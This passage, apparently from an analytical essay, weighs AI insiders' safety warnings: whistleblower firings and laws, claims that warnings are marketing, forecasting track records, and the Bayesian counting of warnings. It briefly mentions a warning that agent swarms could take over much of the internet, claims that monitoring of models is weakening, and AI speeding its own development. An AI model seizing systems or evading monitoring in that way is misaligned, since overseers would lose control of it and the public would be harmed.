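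Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't described the rest of what it found. Koch and Turner are not neutral either, since Koch leads AIWI and Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in protest. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on who is right. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three say that former colleagues have become "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that were previously normal. An employee who isn't sure why the three lost their jobs has a reason to avoid evaluators, even if the official explanation is true.

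Anonymity offers some protection, but less than people may think. In one case AIWI describes, OpenAI's security team gave a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and email to identify which employees had seen the information in a leaked story.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that most American whistleblower laws protect private-sector workers only when they report that somebody has broken a law. Three Republican and three Democratic senators wrote the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* to protect AI workers who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026, and tried in late September to pass it without a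 vote. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it was still pending in November.

California's SB 53 covers frontier AI, but only for risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. According to Mondaq, New York attorney general Letitia James invited AI company staff to send her confidential complaints.

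These laws would help an employee who finds that her company skipped a safety test. They would do much less for a researcher who thinks alignment methods are improving too slowly. He has no violation to report, and a danger that might arrive in 2030 may not count as "specific", so he relies mostly on his employer's tolerance.

### Whether warnings are good for business

Critics say the incentives run the other way and reward talk of extinction. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn that AI could wipe out humanity are really saying that their work matters more than anything and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the milder point that such warnings can double as advertising, which could be true even of sincere warnings.

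Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American housing before the 2008 crash, suspects another motive. In the Tom's Guide article *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argues that a slowdown would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from the Chinese and open-source developers who are catching up.

The run-up to the companies' stock market listings is a reasonable place to test this. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes the events of early June 2026. On 1 June Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares, and around the same time it published a paper calling for a coordinated slowdown or pause. On 8 June OpenAI also filed, and Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body with the power to slow development. Anthropic released its most powerful public model on 9 June, and Amodei published an essay calling for binding regulation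 on 10 June. This looks bad, and a company using fear as advertising might well behave this way. But so might a company that believed its own warnings and refused to slow down alone, which is how both companies describe themselves.

Anthropic's share prospectus in October is better evidence. If fear of extinction attracted investors, a document written to sell shares would be the place to use it. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. However, companies list risks partly so that shareholders can't later complain they weren't told, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found the Pentagon and Amodei's personal reputation on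 the same list. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and had played down the danger "quite a lot". So the company sounded calmer to investors than its head of alignment science had in public a few weeks before, which counts against the idea that the warnings are mainly a sales pitch.

Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* adds that employees' warnings would be very poor marketing, because they encourage politicians to hold hearings and propose pauses just when the companies need to grow. Altman has since put off OpenAI's listing beyond 2026, calling this an "ill-advised moment" because of the safety work still to do. Burry thinks the delay also helps the companies, by giving them time and making their technology sound more powerful. Between them, critics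 have now treated both filing for a listing and postponing one as signs of self-interest, so neither decision can be much evidence of it.

The companies' requests to legislators are harder to explain away. Massachusetts legislators have proposed requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. OpenAI has opposed mandatory audits, although Pachocki favours outside auditors. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic broke with OpenAI and Google over the plan. But Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill that Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, found disappointing. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only by convincing a single federal court that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and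 the order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also bar states from requiring independent evaluations.

A company's general statements that AI is dangerous deserve less weight than the specific restrictions it accepts. That is a weak reason to discount its employees' views, though. Pachocki may well want audits while OpenAI's lobbyists fight them, and Coxon had no product to sell after he left.

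People who speak out can benefit personally. Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, and Silverman had already called resignation letters a kind of job application. But the rewards are uneven. Three of AIWI's six named whistleblowers founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, while Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000 and still can't find work. Career prospects also poorly explain why somebody like Hubinger would speak out, since he criticised his employer's readiness while keeping his senior job there.

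### How past forecasts turned out

If insiders and other experts had a good record of predicting AI, their warnings would deserve more trust. The best comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022 and described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants were experts on threats to humanity, including AI, and "superforecasters", people who had already proved accurate about near-term events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

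| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. People close to the field may therefore be worth listening to when they say that something is coming sooner than outsiders expect. But the institute found that across all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

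The tournament didn't help show whose views on extinction to believe, though that was one of its aims. The institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The answered questions didn't cover alignment methods, so they can't show whether the pessimists or the optimists understand those methods better.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year, yet it happened within roughly a year. Murphy and colleagues also found that nearly all the experts' forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. The lab leaders' expectations have proved closer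 to the truth on mathematics, but their boldest claim is still unresolved because superintelligence hasn't arrived.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel again in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours, with 80% success, on METR's test by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The median expert also expected AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century. The institute's definition of AGI was demanding, but experts whose forecast for December was nearly reached within three weeks should perhaps be less sure of their forecast for 2050.

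Not every forecast has been too slow. Respondents to a public survey about 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, underestimated AI companies' revenue, and overestimated how much public attention AI would get, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as a way to track the view that automated AI research will bring a surge in capabilities, so the respondents had probably thought more about rapid progress than most people.

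Former insiders also change their minds. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo moved his expected date for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Revising a forecast is sensible when the evidence changes, but these shifts are a good reason not to treat any one of his dates as settled.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in October that there was about a 50% chance "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. A news report about his warning, republished by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, includes the objection that such claims are unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them. Big Technology similarly calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics.

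They are right that a single forecast of this kind can never be scored against events. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity is still here in 2036, the first will have given survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the result favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If humanity is extinct, nobody will be left to check. Researchers also can't estimate the probability from past cases, because there are none. Surveys also showed that their answers change with the wording of the question.

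This doesn't mean the number should be zero, or that people should ignore the risk when making decisions. Someone who refuses to give a probability still has to decide whether to build the next model. A figure like Irving's is best read as a short statement of how worried he is after years of work on the problem. It's useful for comparing him with others who answered the same question, but a precise calculation based on it would be misleading.

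People can, however, check the steps toward a catastrophe. Tests in secure settings could show by autumn 2027 whether a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet, as Amodei warned in September. METR is already trying to measure whether AI is speeding up its own development, as Christiano predicted. If forecasts like these keep coming true, the people who made them deserve more attention on the questions that can't be tested. The tournament's result suggests caution even then, since accuracy about the near future wasn't associated with any particular view of extinction.

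### Counting several warnings

Ten warnings are sometimes, but not always, ten times as persuasive as one. An example with invented numbers shows when.

Suppose a listener thinks safety work is as likely to be lagging as keeping up. Suppose also that a typical researcher has a 40% chance of speaking out if safety is lagging and a 20% chance if it isn't. A warning is then twice as likely if safety is lagging, so hearing one doubles the odds from even to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. Ten independent warnings raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, and the listener should be about 99.9% sure that safety is lagging.

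But if the ten work on two neighbouring teams, have read the same transcripts and discuss them with one another, together they may know no more than two independent people would. The odds would then double only twice, to 4 to 1. The probability would be 80%, which is still a good reason to worry but far from certainty.

The real warnings are only partly independent of one another. Coxon, Engels, Chughtai and Robinson had all signed the same open letter, and Robinson wrote that he agreed with other staff who had recently left. But they came from three companies and had worked on different models. News coverage can also make one warning look like two. For example, the report on Formosa Deportiva attributes to Anthropic the estimate of more than 10% that Hubinger had given as his personal view.

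Warnings that would have appeared anyway are almost no evidence that safety is lagging. If a campaigner has a 95% chance of warning in any given month when safety is lagging and a 90% chance when it isn't, his warning multiplies the odds that it is lagging by 95/90, or about 1.06, which takes a listener from 50% to 51%. Warnings from ten such people, all independent, would only take her to 63%. Anthropic's risk factors are a real example, because companies going public commonly disclose long lists of them, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The same problem affects the number of alarmed insiders, because the labs employ thousands of people and a few would probably speak out even if safety work were going fairly well.

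Predictable reassurance is equally weak evidence. If a spokesperson would say that the company takes safety seriously whether or not it does, the statement gives listeners no reason to believe it.

### Using insider statements

The most useful statements are specific enough to check. "Neither company is acting responsibly" may be true, but it's hard to know what would disprove it. Wang's claim that she reported the stray email within minutes is a smaller matter, but OpenAI's records could settle it. When an insider says that monitoring is getting worse, a listener can ask which model, which test and compared with what. Pachocki's version of that claim was easier to check because OpenAI published figures for successive models.

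Insider views also deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Pachocki has good commercial reasons to call OpenAI's monitoring reliable, so he is more believable when he says it's weakening. Safety researchers get jobs and budgets because people think the problem is serious, so they are more believable when they say alignment is on track, as Garriga-Alonso did before leaving the field. The same claim deserves less weight from an Anthropic executive while the company is selling shares. But interests are often mixed, and a statement that costs someone money may still win them admiration.

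Where possible, outsiders should put the same question to everyone instead of waiting for volunteers. Suppose that ten independent researchers, each with the same 40% and 20% chances as before, all answer whether safety is falling behind, and three say yes. Someone who heard only those three would multiply the odds by eight and be 89% confident that safety was lagging. But each "no" is also evidence, with a 60% chance if safety is lagging and an 80% chance if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds by 0.75. Three yeses and seven noes together multiply the odds by 2³ × 0.75⁷, or about 1.07, so someone who heard all ten answers would be only 52% confident that safety was lagging.

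This works only if people can answer freely. If some of the seven said no because they feared losing their shares or had just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, their answers would count for much less, and the right figure would be between 52% and 89%.
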